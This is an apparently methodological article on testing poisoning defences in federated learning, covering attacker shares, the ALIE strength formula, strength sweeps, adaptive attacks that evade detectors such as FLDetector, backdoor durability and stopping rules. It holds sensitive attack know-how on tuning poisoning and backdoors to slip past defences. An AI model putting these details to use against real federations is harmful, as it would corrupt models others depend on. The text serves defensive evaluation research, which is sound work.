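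The share of clients an attacker can plausibly control depends on how it obtains them. Mozaffari and colleagues describe two bodies of research. In one, the attacker takes over real devices and controls less than 1% of the federation. In the other, it registers fake clients and controls more than 10%. They assume that a hijacked device costs one dollar and that one in a hundred has the application and its data, so 100 real clients cost $10,000, while 112 fake ones cost $112. The prices are only illustrative, but they show why 10% may be realistic for a service with open registration and unrealistic for a phone keyboard whose maker blocks fake accounts.

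If one of ten hospitals in a cross-silo federation is compromised, the attacker share is 10%. Clients are not sampled, so the compromised hospital takes part in every round.

The argument about realistic shares was already prominent in 2022, when Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues published *Back to the Drawing Board*, a critique of poisoning research from the standpoint of production systems. According to Khan and colleagues, the paper concluded that simple, low-overhead defences make federated learning highly robust once the attacker faces practical limits.

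Khan and colleagues then tested plain averaging on StackOverflow, with 50 clients per round and 1,500 rounds. The attack did substantial damage when 20% of clients were malicious. The damage shrank as that share fell and eventually disappeared, but the paper first gives 5% as the share below which the attack has no effect, and then gives 2%. Readers can therefore safely conclude only that the attack has no effect below 2%. A 2% share is still about 6,000 devices. It means an average of one malicious client per round, and at least one in 64% of rounds.

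This result seems to contradict the warning that a single faulty client can skew a plain average arbitrarily. Mozaffari and colleagues left plain averaging out of their experiments because of that risk. The likely explanation is the size of the malicious updates. One client can move the average arbitrarily far only if it sends a large enough update, and the StackOverflow test used one attack with its own way of choosing that size. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its updates, which may have limited the damage in any one round.

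The experiment therefore shows that this attack fails in this set-up when the share of malicious clients is small, but not that plain averaging is safe whenever that share is below 2%. Khan and colleagues note that the 2022 study found some damage to plain averaging when only 0.01% of clients were malicious, on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records.

### What the attacker knows

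An attacker always knows the data of the clients it controls and the shared model the server sends out. Many simulations assume it also knows the aggregation rule and every honest client's update in the current round. Khan and colleagues make both assumptions unless they state otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call attacks that use other clients' updates "omniscient". Most of the model-poisoning attacks in their benchmark are of this kind, including ALIE and MinSum.

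Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to see honest clients' updates, because a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest one before computing its own update and might then miss the round's deadline. In their simulations, malicious clients see only one another's updates. This limits an attacker with few clients more than one with many, since an attacker with a single client has no second update from which to estimate how much honest updates vary.

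Mozaffari and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps the attacker. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients with a Dirichlet split at alpha = 0.5, and the server sampled 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds. At one extreme, all the malicious clients were fake and the attacker had no real data. At the other, they were all real clients that the attacker had taken over. In between, the attacker took over a few real clients and trained an image generator on their data to produce data for the fake ones. The table gives the shared model's highest accuracy in any round, as a median over five seeds.

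| Attacker | Median, 20% malicious | Norm clipping, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | 32.8% | 52.5% |
| One real client, the rest fake | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| Three real clients, the rest fake | 11.7% | 46.2% |
| Five real clients, the rest fake | 11.5% | 44.8% |
| Real clients only | 10.6% | 41.7% |

The attacker share is 20% in every row, yet accuracy with the median as the aggregation rule ranges from 32.8% down to almost random guessing. Most of that drop comes from giving the attacker access to a single real client. At a share of 10%, accuracy with the median was 49.0% when all malicious clients were fake and 33.1% when all were real.

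The rows differ in more than the attacker's knowledge. The attacker without data used a simpler attack, which pulls the shared model towards a randomly initialised one, whereas the others optimised their updates against the aggregation rule. Taking over real clients also removed their honest contributions from training, whereas fake clients were added without removing any honest ones. The rows with one, three and five real clients use the same method and nearly the same number of honest clients, so the differences between them are better evidence about the value of data to the attacker. Those differences are less than two points with the median and nearly five with norm clipping.

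The scoring also favours the defences because it uses the highest accuracy in any round. That round may have come before the attack took full effect, so the final models may have been less accurate than the scores in the table.

### One attack, many strengths

Even if two papers use the same attack with the same share and knowledge, the size of its deviation can differ. ALIE, which shifts each parameter z standard deviations (σ) away from the honest mean, is a good example because it comes with a formula for z. In the account that Zhang and colleagues give, the default is the largest z that satisfies

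Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − f)

where n is the number of clients, f is the number of malicious ones, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution. It looks for the farthest point at which the malicious clients, together with the honest clients beyond them, still make up a majority. The more malicious clients there are, the fewer honest ones have to lie beyond that point, so z grows.

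With 4 malicious clients out of 20, the right-hand side is 9/16 and z is about 0.16. With 24 out of 50, it is 24/26 and z is about 1.43. The table includes other cases and shows how far the attack would move a plain average, calculated as z multiplied by the attacker share.

| Clients | Malicious | Share | Default z | Shift of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.03 σ |
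| 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 σ |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.29 | 0.06 σ |
| 50 | 24 | 48% | 1.43 | 0.68 σ |

With its default setting, ALIE shifts the average about 22 times as far when 24 of 50 clients are malicious as when four of 20 are. When two of ten are malicious, the default setting makes them send exactly the honest mean, so there is no attack.

This last case could easily arise by accident. In a simulation that samples ten of 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a round contains two malicious clients on average. If the code computes z from the numbers in each round, the attack disappears in rounds with two malicious clients. If it computes z once from the whole federation, z is 0.29 throughout. Readers of a paper that reports "ALIE, default parameters" can't tell which calculation it used.

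The formula also does not account for the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that ALIE lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. These averages cover both kinds of data division, two training algorithms and all the aggregation rules in the benchmark. They attribute the weak result on CIFAR-10 to the small default z and recommend tuning it by hand. Without that tuning, withstanding ALIE on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark is weak evidence for a defence, because the attack barely lowers accuracy on average across the aggregation rules.

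### Why strength has to be swept

A larger deviation can do less harm, because many defences discard updates that lie too far from the rest. In the five-client example from the first section, the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.05, and the malicious client tries to pull the result down. The server uses a version of multi-Krum that discards the update with the highest score and averages the other four.

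| Malicious update | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| −10 | −1.16 | 1.05 |

An experimenter who tests only −10 will conclude that multi-Krum is perfect and plain averaging is useless. Testing only 0.7 would instead make multi-Krum look worse than no defence, because it keeps the malicious update and discards the honest 1.3. Both results are correct for the strength tested. Multi-Krum does worst at a strength just below the point where it starts to discard the malicious update.

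That point depends on the data and the defence's settings. If the honest updates were more spread out, multi-Krum would tolerate a larger deviation. In the experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues, raising the norm-clipping limit from 0.5 to 2 increased the loss of accuracy on FEMNIST from 29.9 to 34.6 points when 30% of clients were malicious. So an attack strength that suits one defence and data split may be far too large or too small for another.

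In the same example, the trimmed mean returns 0.97 for any malicious value of 0.8 or less, so its error levels off instead of returning to zero. A comparison at a single attack strength could therefore rank multi-Krum above or below the trimmed mean, depending on the strength chosen.

**In a strength sweep, the experimenter runs the same attack at several deviations against every defence and reports the whole curve.** For ALIE, this could mean values of z from 0.1 to 3 or more, spaced closely enough to find the worst point for each defence. For sign flipping, it would mean varying the factor that multiplies the reversed update. If the curve is still falling at the largest deviation tested, the range is too short. The sweep should also include plain averaging, because its curve shows which strengths would do harm if the server used no defence.

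Some attacks do part of this search themselves. In the earlier Fashion-MNIST comparison at alpha = 0.1, one such optimised attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy to 51%, compared with 59% under a static attack. A test with only the static attack would therefore have understated the loss by eight points. The static attack takes its direction from the signs of the average honest update. The optimised attack fits its direction to the data and searches for the most damaging size in every round. According to Khan and colleagues, this is why it is generally stronger, especially when clients differ a lot.

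However, optimised attacks aren't always the most harmful. Khan and colleagues criticise papers that test only simple attacks such as random noise and sign flipping, but both attacks were effective in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over all the aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, and sign flipping to 54.2%. MinMax and MinSum, which optimise their distance from honest updates, lowered it only to 65.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trying too hard to stay close to honest updates can weaken an attack.

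The two findings are compatible. Simple attacks expose rules that can't cope with large deviations, and several rules in the benchmark have that weakness. Simple attacks are a much weaker test of rules designed to remove large deviations, so subtler attacks matter for those rules. A test suite needs both kinds of attack, and a paper should report the worst result for each defence as well as the average, because an attacker can choose which attack to use.

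### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones in a particular way. An attack that predates the defence may happen to fit that assumption, so the defence can succeed without facing an attacker who knows how it works. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so it tests the assumption directly.

FLDetector had made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but Khan and colleagues then designed an attack around its method of scoring clients. Against this attack, with FedAvg and 20% malicious clients, FLDetector missed every malicious client on both datasets and two-thirds of them on CIFAR-10. It caught all the malicious clients in only two of the 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and attacker share that they tried.

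Eight of those combinations used FEMNIST, where the detector had already missed every malicious client without an adaptive attack, so they add little evidence. A missed client also isn't necessarily harmful. An attacker can always avoid detection by behaving honestly, and an update that stays close to what the server expects may do little damage. The 32 results are detection rates and don't measure how much accuracy the shared model lost. A complete test of a detector measures both, since a successful attack has to escape detection and do harm.

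Adaptive attacks also matter when comparing old and new defences. Researchers have had years to design attacks against Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. The static attack that Khan and colleagues used comes in versions tailored to these three rules, and ALIE was designed to attack Krum and the trimmed mean, among others. If a paper uses these attacks to compare its new defence with the older rules, only the older rules face attacks designed for them. The new defence may then do better only because nobody has yet tried to break it. The ProDiGy comparison, for instance, included no attack designed for ProDiGy.

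The experimenter can reduce this bias by designing at least one attack for the new defence, with full knowledge of its rule and parameters. The experimenter should first show that the attack damages plain averaging, because otherwise its failure against the defence is hard to interpret. Resisting an attack that damages plain averaging and was designed for the defence is better evidence of robustness than resisting a standard list of attacks. It isn't proof, because someone else may find a stronger attack. An attack by independent researchers is more convincing, because the designers of a defence have little incentive to search hard for one that defeats it.

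### Can a test exaggerate the danger?

Weak attacks make defences look better than they are, which is the error Khan and colleagues stress. Chen and colleagues stress the opposite error, that papers exaggerate attacks by assuming large attacker shares, fixed participation and access to honest clients' updates. They propose that an attacker should control between 1% and 10% of clients, that these clients should be sampled at random like the rest, and that the attacker should not scale up its updates.

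The last condition is debatable. Some attack papers allow scaling because they assume secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The server then can't notice that one update is unusually large. Chen and colleagues reply that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined don't use secure aggregation, but by their own list four of the nine do.

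Their survey gives a better reason to measure attacks without any defence. It lists 14 platforms and simulators from companies and universities, and 11 of them have no protection against poisoning. For operators of those systems, the relevant figure is the damage under plain averaging.

Chen and colleagues tested up to six backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables. In each round, the server sampled ten of the 100 clients and combined their updates by plain averaging. They varied the attacker share from 1% to 10%, compared an "ideal" setting with a "practical" one, and measured the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds.

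In the ideal setting, several attacks were almost completely successful on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results depended much more on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger remained effective, while three others had much lower success rates at every attacker share. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack that divides its trigger among several clients had a high success rate at one attacker share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. An operator would probably notice the collapse. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.

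Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their conclusion that unrealistic assumptions about participation are one reason researchers overestimate the risk. Their ideal setting has IID data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, while their practical one has a Dirichlet split at alpha = 0.9, devices of unequal speed and some lost updates. The attacker shares are the same in both, and the setup lists no difference in how the server samples clients, so the comparison shows the combined effect of three kinds of heterogeneity. An experiment on participation would keep the clients the same and compare sampling them at random with fixing the number of malicious clients in each round.

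The strength of the attacks is also uncertain. The paper does not report the triggers, the fraction of data poisoned or the scaling factors, and says that some of these were adjusted during implementation. An attack that did badly in the practical setting might have done better with different values. In some cases, a larger share of attackers produced a lower success rate. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are unreliable in practice, but it could also come from random variation between runs.

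The results cover only backdoors and include no defences. Chen and colleagues left out their untargeted results as incomplete. The results support only the conclusion that a backdoor's success under IID data and ideal conditions is a poor guide to its success among more varied clients. They can't show which defences are unnecessary, and they don't contradict Khan and colleagues' finding that heterogeneity makes untargeted attacks on the trimmed mean more damaging. Plain averaging doesn't filter updates, so an attacker gains nothing when honest updates are spread out enough to hide a malicious one.

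### Worst-case tests and deployment tests

Much of the disagreement about realistic attackers comes from confusing worst-case tests with deployment tests. A worst-case test checks whether any attacker within stated limits can break a defence, while a deployment test estimates how much harm a plausible attacker would do to a particular federation. The same four settings take different values in each.

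| Setting | Worst-case test | Deployment test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker share | Up to the largest share that the defence claims to tolerate | A range estimated for the federation in question |
| Participation | Include rounds with an unusually high number of malicious clients | Random sampling, with dropouts and missed deadlines |
| Knowledge | The defence, its parameters and all honest updates | The defence, if public, and what malicious clients can learn from one another |
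| Deviation | The most harmful value in a sweep, plus an adaptive attack | The most harmful value that the attacker could find with that knowledge |

Both tests should try a range of sizes for the attacker's deviation. A real attacker with few clients and little information still has a reason to choose the most damaging update available, so making the attack arbitrarily weak makes a deployment test easier to pass but no more realistic.

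Worst-case and deployment tests also support different conclusions. In a worst-case test, one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, however unlikely the attacker is. But the size of the damage doesn't predict the loss in deployment. Attacks badly damaged the StackOverflow model when 20% of clients were malicious, but an operator who expects at most 0.1% can infer almost nothing from this about their own loss. A deployment test can estimate that loss, and it may show that plain averaging is good enough. It can't establish that a defence is robust in general, because the attacker may have more clients or better information than the operator assumed.

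A small simulation can also misrepresent a large deployment. With 100 clients, the smallest nonzero attacker share is 1%, so the simulation can't represent a share of 0.01%. Matching the real system's attacker share and number of clients per round gives roughly the right number of malicious clients in each round, but each client takes part more often than it would in the real system. With 50 clients per round, each client in a simulation of 1,000 takes part once every 20 rounds on average, while each client in a real system of 300,000 takes part once every 6,000 rounds. A detector that depends on each client's history would therefore have far more information in the simulation than in the real system.

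For a small cross-silo federation, the two kinds of test are nearly the same. If ten hospitals all take part in every round and one is compromised, the attacker controls a tenth of the clients in every round. The main remaining uncertainty is how much the attacker knows about the other hospitals. An operator can bound this by running the test twice, once giving the attacker full access to the honest updates and once giving it only the compromised hospital's own data. If the defence does well in both runs, the operator doesn't need to decide which is more realistic.

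## Choosing the number of rounds and the training schedule

The harm done by an attacker with a fixed share of clients and fixed strength can vary greatly with the length of training. The number of rounds differs widely between experiments, even within one paper. Khan and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, 200 on FEMNIST and, with FedSGD, 2,000 on MNIST. Chen and colleagues used 500 rounds for text and tables and 2,000 for images. A short run can end before the server has drawn an unlucky sample of clients or before small errors have added up. It can also end while a backdoor is still fading or a slow defence is still learning.

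### Rare rounds

In the earlier set-up, 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round. By the hypergeometric formula, malicious clients form a majority (six or more of the ten) in 0.39% of rounds, or about one in 254. The chance of at least one such round in T rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.0039)ᵀ.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Majority in a given round | At least once in 50 rounds | In 200 rounds | In 1,000 rounds |
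|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.39% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 malicious clients, a 50-round test has an 82% chance of containing no round in which most of the selected clients are malicious. A median-based defence would probably pass such a test without being exposed to the one situation in which colluding attackers can set the median to any value.

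Milder failures show up much sooner. Krum's guarantee allows at most three malicious clients among ten. Since 11% of rounds include four or more, even a 50-round run should contain about five or six rounds in which the guarantee doesn't hold. The number of rounds a test needs therefore depends on how many malicious clients it takes to break the defence.

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, use a similar calculation to argue that a defence must tolerate far more malicious clients than the average round contains. (FedVal is a defence that scores updates on a small validation set held by the server.) In their example, the server samples 30 clients, 10% of all clients are malicious, and the defence works if at most 40% of the sample is malicious. They conclude that an attack is very likely to break this limit within 25,000 rounds.

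The calculation doesn't match the example. It counts rounds with nine or more malicious clients, but nine of 30 is 30%, and exceeding 40% requires 13. With their binomial formula, rounds with nine or more occur 0.20% of the time, which gives an 87% chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds. Rounds with 13 or more occur 0.00023% of the time, which gives a 5.6% chance of at least one in 25,000 rounds. The general argument still holds, since nine is three times the average, but a defence that tolerated 40% would be fairly safe in this example.

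A long run makes a majority round likely, but the final score may still not reflect its effect. Suppose the model needs 20 rounds to recover from one. A 1,000-round run contains about four majority rounds, but the chance that one falls in the last 20 rounds is only about 8%. The experimenter can instead force a majority round at a chosen point and record how far accuracy falls and how long it takes to recover. Results from this stress test belong in a separate column from those with random sampling.

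### Small biases that add up

Some attacks work by doing a little harm in every round. When all 100 clients take part and 20 are malicious, ALIE's default setting shifts a plain average by about 0.06 standard deviations (σ) of the honest updates. Even without an attack, the average of 80 honest updates varies by about 0.11 σ from round to round, so the attack is hard to notice in any single round.

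Over many rounds, the noise in honest clients' updates partly cancels, but the attacker's shift adds up because it always points the same way. If the noise is independent from round to round, its total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the attacker's total shift grows linearly.

| Rounds | Total shift from the attack | Typical total noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 σ | 0.11 σ | 0.5 |
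| 4 | 0.23 σ | 0.22 σ | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.4 σ | 0.56 σ | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.7 σ | 1.1 σ | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 57 σ | 3.5 σ | 16 |

An attacker who chose a new random direction each round would lose this advantage, and their total after 100 rounds would be about 0.6 σ instead of 5.7 σ. Researchers have started to design attacks that rely on consistency across rounds, such as PoisonedFL (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), which Chen and colleagues cite. A benchmark that includes only attacks designed one round at a time may understate what an attacker can do over a long run.

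### Why memory helps

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi made the accumulation argument in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, malicious clients can use attacks such as ALIE to coordinate over many rounds and stealthily prevent convergence, and an aggregation rule needs information from earlier rounds to resist them. A rule that uses only the current round is limited to the case in the first row of the table, where the attack is smaller than the noise.

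Their remedy has two parts. First, clients send local momentum instead of their latest gradient. If a client gives 90% of the weight to its previous average and 10% to the new gradient, the random part of its update shrinks to about 23% of its former size, while a steady signal stays the same. Honest updates then lie closer together, which makes ALIE's shift smaller.

Second, the server uses centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result v and computes

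new v = v + average over clients of (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is client i's momentum and τ is the largest distance from v that counts. Suppose v is 1, τ is 0.5 and five clients send the familiar values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 20. The server treats the malicious 20 as 1.5, and the result is 1.14, compared with an honest average of 1.05. However large a number the fifth client sends, it can move v by at most 0.1.

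Even this rule has to be tested over several rounds, because its error still accumulates before levelling off. If all five clients repeat the same values, the result rises from 1.14 to 1.17 and settles at 1.175, where the honest clients' influence cancels the attacker's. The error grows from 0.09 after one round to 0.125 in the long run.

Momentum also removes only the noise that changes from round to round. If one hospital's patients always differ from another's, averaging over time doesn't remove that difference, and an attacker can still disguise malicious updates as part of it. IID data has no such lasting differences between clients, so it gives a memory-based defence the most favourable test conditions.

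### FedSGD and FedAvg under attack

Khan and colleagues compare two results for the same attack on MNIST. In the original FedRecover study, which used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. In their own run, which used FedAvg for 50 rounds, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%. They conclude that FedAvg is more resilient because it converges quickly and leaves the attacker little time.

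The two results come from studies with different training settings, and one run gave the attacker 40 times as many rounds as the other. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap is due to the algorithm and how much to stopping early. Fast training wasn't enough to protect the model on CIFAR-10, where Khan and colleagues used FedAvg for only 100 rounds and accuracy still fell by as much as 50 points.

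The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares the algorithms more systematically. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the benchmark's aggregation rules. "Local steps" means FedAvg-style training.

| Attack | FedSGD, IID | Local steps, IID | FedSGD, Dirichlet 0.5 | Local steps, Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 98.5% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 81.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
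| Random noise | 58.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% | 76.9% |
| ALIE | 88.7% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 56.8% |
| MinSum | 87.9% | 91.0% | 26.0% | 24.5% |

Local steps reduce the damage from the model-poisoning attacks on average, but an experimenter can't assume that they help against a particular attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the attacks do more harm with FedSGD, because frequent aggregation lets malicious deviations accumulate. Most results in the table support this, but with IID data, ALIE does about eight points of damage with FedSGD and 45 with local steps, and with the Dirichlet split, MinSum does equal damage with both.

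Backdoor attacks, by contrast, tend to succeed more often with local steps. On IID MNIST data, the success rate of BadNets, an attack that adds a fixed trigger to training images, rose from 50.1% with FedSGD to 63.0% with local steps. For Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, it rose from 15.2% to 74.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that local steps let an attacker embed the backdoor gradually without hurting ordinary accuracy. However, Neurotoxin's success rate on IID CIFAR-10 data fell from 26.8% to 17.2%. Still, anyone who recommends FedAvg as a protection based only on untargeted attacks may be recommending a setting in which backdoors work better.

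### When training continues after convergence

Operators don't always stop training when the model converges. A phone keyboard has to keep up with new words, so its model may train for as long as the product exists. If FedAvg resists poisoning only because training ends early, it offers little protection in such a system.

A simple model shows what can happen. Suppose the loss is μθ²/2, so the best value of θ is 0 and μ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The attacker adds a constant bias b to every average gradient. Then

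θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(μθₜ − b)

and θ moves towards b/μ, closing a fraction ημ of the remaining gap each round. A larger step size η makes training faster, but it doesn't change b/μ. In this model, fast convergence only brings the damage forward.

Real models have many parameters, and the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. This example has one steep direction with μ = 1 and one flat direction with μ = 0.01, and uses η = 0.1 and b = 0.05. The model starts at its best point, as if honest training had already converged.

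| Rounds under attack | Shift, steep direction | Shift, flat direction | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.12 |

The steep direction settles within 50 rounds. By then the attack has done about 1% of its eventual damage, and an experimenter watching the loss would see almost nothing wrong. The rest of the damage comes from the flat direction, where honest clients' updates counteract the attack only weakly. Neural networks are far more complicated than this example, so its numbers can't be used to predict results on MNIST, but it shows why an accuracy curve that looks stable at round 50 is weak evidence about round 5,000.

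Training FedSGD and FedAvg for 50 rounds and for 2,000 each, with the same data, network and attacker, would show whether the difference between them comes from the algorithm or the number of rounds. If FedAvg were still at 96% after 2,000 attacked rounds, the algorithm would explain the earlier result. If it had fallen to about 81%, the earlier result would have come from stopping early. A test that needs less compute would save a converged model from a run without an attacker, then introduce the attacker and continue training under each defence.

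The same caution applies to Khan and colleagues' results for FedRecover. With FedAvg on MNIST, FedRecover recovered the model perfectly, but the attack had lowered performance by only two points, so there was little to recover. They also found that retraining without FedRecover did equally well with the same number of exact client updates.

### Backdoors after the attack stops

Later honest training may overwrite a backdoor, so its success rate at the last attacked round doesn't show how long it will last. Chen and colleagues note that recent attack papers measure durability, which is the attack success rate after the attacker stops sending poisoned updates. Measuring durability requires continuing the run after the attack ends.

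Suppose two backdoors both have a success rate of 90% when the attacker leaves. The first loses half its success rate every 50 rounds, and the second every 500. Ten rounds later they are at 78% and 89%, which many readers would regard as similar. After 500 rounds the first is below 0.1% and the second is still at 45%. A defence that made the second backdoor fade as fast as the first would be valuable even if it didn't lower the peak, but a test that stopped when the attack ended would show no benefit.

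The attacker's starting round also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Early in training, honest updates are large and soon change whatever the attacker has planted. They are smaller near convergence, so a backdoor may last longer. A useful design compares two runs, one in which the attacker joins near the beginning and one in which it joins after convergence. The attack lasts the same number of rounds in both, and each run continues for at least that many rounds afterwards. If the server randomly samples 10 of 100 clients each round, a lone malicious client takes part about once in ten rounds, so its backdoor also has time to fade between the rounds it joins.

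### Defences that need more rounds

Short runs can also make defences look worse than they are. Suppose a model has to travel a distance of 100 to reach a good solution, and the average honest update has length 2. Plain averaging gets there in 50 rounds. If the server clips every update to length 0.5, the model needs at least 200 rounds. At round 50 the clipped model has covered at most a quarter of the distance, so stopping the test there would show a large loss of clean accuracy, even though the model could reach the same solution with more rounds. A paper should still report the slowdown, because every round uses bandwidth and battery, but it should report it separately from any loss of final accuracy.

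The number of rounds doesn't show how much client history a defence can use, either. Khan and colleagues ran their StackOverflow test for 1,500 rounds, and more than three-quarters of the users never took part.

Rounds can also differ in how much computation clients do. FedRecover estimates most client updates from stored ones and asks clients for exact updates only in some rounds. Khan and colleagues compared it with retraining from scratch on honest clients, giving each method about 40 rounds' worth of exact updates. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy and retraining about 80%. Counting the estimated rounds too would have made FedRecover's training run appear much longer than retraining.

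### Learning-rate schedules

Many training programs reduce the step size as they go, so a late round may move the model far less than an early one. A rough way to compare schedules is by their number of full-rate rounds, which is the sum of the step sizes divided by the first step size. The table lists this number for five runs of 1,000 rounds.

| Schedule for the server's step size | Full-rate rounds in total | In the last 100 rounds |
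|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cut tenfold at round 500 | 550 | 10 |
| Cut a hundredfold at round 500 | 505 | 1 |
| Falls in a straight line to zero | 500 | 5 |
| Proportional to 1/t | 7.5 | 0.1 |

A paper that uses the third schedule can truthfully report 1,000 rounds, but the last 500 move the model only about as far as five rounds at the original learning rate. A small bias therefore accumulates very little in those last 500 rounds. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each round samples ten, the chance that malicious clients form a majority in at least one round is 98% over the whole run, but 86% over the first 500 rounds, when such a round could do full damage. The accuracy curve will look reassuringly flat after round 500 under nearly any defence, because the model is barely changing.

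The same schedule makes backdoors look durable. If the attacker leaves at round 500, the following 500 honest rounds can do very little to overwrite the backdoor. An experimenter might then attribute its persistence to the attack's design when the schedule caused it.

The effect of lowering the step size also depends on whether the server or the clients lower it. Lowering the server's step size shrinks honest and malicious contributions by the same factor. If the clients lower their own learning rate instead, honest updates become shorter, but a malicious client can keep its updates the same length. After a hundredfold cut in the clients' rate, a malicious update of fixed length is about a hundred times as large relative to the honest ones, and a fixed norm limit that was tight at the start is far too loose. Late rounds could then be the most dangerous of the run, at least if the attack doesn't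 scale itself to the honest updates.

Honest updates tend to shrink towards the end of training even without a schedule. Zhang and colleagues point out that random noise becomes more disruptive as a model converges, because honest updates vary less. They also suggest the noise becomes harder to identify, because honest updates start to resemble a normal distribution.

The simplest remedy is to keep the server and client step sizes constant in the main comparison and run the intended deployment schedule as a second condition. If a model won't train well without a decreasing step size, the paper should report the full-rate total alongside the number of rounds and say whether the server or the clients reduce their step size.

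### Scoring the last rounds

Accuracy under attack often fluctuates from round to round, so the final round's score depends partly on when the simulation stopped. Reporting the best round's score is no better, because it hides any later collapse in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues use the last 10% of rounds instead. For backdoors, they report the mean attack success rate over that window and its standard deviation, which they call a variance. They report the same two figures for ordinary accuracy, to show whether the attack would be noticeable. For untargeted attacks, they subtract the attacked model's accuracy from the clean model's in each round and report the mean and standard deviation of the difference.

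The printed formula has an off-by-one error. For a run of 100 rounds, it adds up the success rates from rounds 90 to 100, which is 11 values, but divides by ten. A steady success rate of 95% would therefore come out as 104.5%. Starting the sum at round 91 fixes this.

The next table shows invented accuracies under attack for the last ten rounds of a 100-round run.

| Defence | Rounds 91 to 100 (%) | Final round | Mean | Standard deviation |
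|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74, 75, 74, 73, 75, 74, 74, 75, 73, 73 | 73% | 74% | 0.8 |
| B | 80, 52, 78, 45, 79, 81, 50, 77, 48, 80 | 80% | 67% | 15 |

B scores seven points higher than A in the final round, but A's mean score is seven points higher than B's. B would have scored 48% if the simulation had stopped one round earlier.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of instability in their own backdoor tests. Several attacks had competitive mean success rates but large deviations, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and the two tabular datasets. They argue that final-round scores can reverse the ranking of attacks. That is plausible, but their plots don't show final-round scores alongside the means and deviations, so it isn't clear how often the ranking reverses.

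The mean and standard deviation still don't show the trend. If accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 62% over ten rounds, the mean is 71% and the standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points. Both figures are the same if accuracy rises steadily from 62% to 80%. In the first case, the defence is failing as the attack's effects accumulate, while in the second it may only be slow. Reporting the change in mean accuracy from the first half of the window to the second distinguishes the two cases.

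The length of the window also depends on the total number of rounds. In the example with 20 malicious clients, the last tenth of a 2,000-round run is 200 rounds and has a 55% chance of including a majority round, while the last tenth of a 50-round run is five rounds and has a 2% chance. The deviation within a window measures how unsteady one run is, but it is weak evidence of how much the result would change with another seed.

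### When to stop

The experimenter should set the stopping rule before comparing defences. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop while their favoured defence is ahead. The rule below covers the problems described above, though its exact thresholds are a matter of judgement.

1. Run every defence without an attack and find the round at which the slowest one levels off. Multiply that number by three.
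2. Choose the rare event that should appear in the test, such as a malicious majority, and calculate its probability p per round. About 3/p rounds give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
3. For backdoors, add up the rounds before the attack, the rounds under attack and an equally long period after it.
4. Take the largest of these numbers as the horizon for every defence, including plain averaging.
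5. At the end, compare each curve's mean over the last tenth of the run with its mean over the tenth before. If any of them has changed by more than a point, extend all the runs by half and check again, up to a limit set in advance.

Suppose the slowest defence levels off at round 300, which requires a run of 900 rounds. A malicious majority with p = 0.39% requires about 760 rounds, and a backdoor attack from round 300 to round 600, followed for another 300 rounds, requires 900. The horizon is then 900 rounds, and the final check compares rounds 721 to 810 with rounds 811 to 900.

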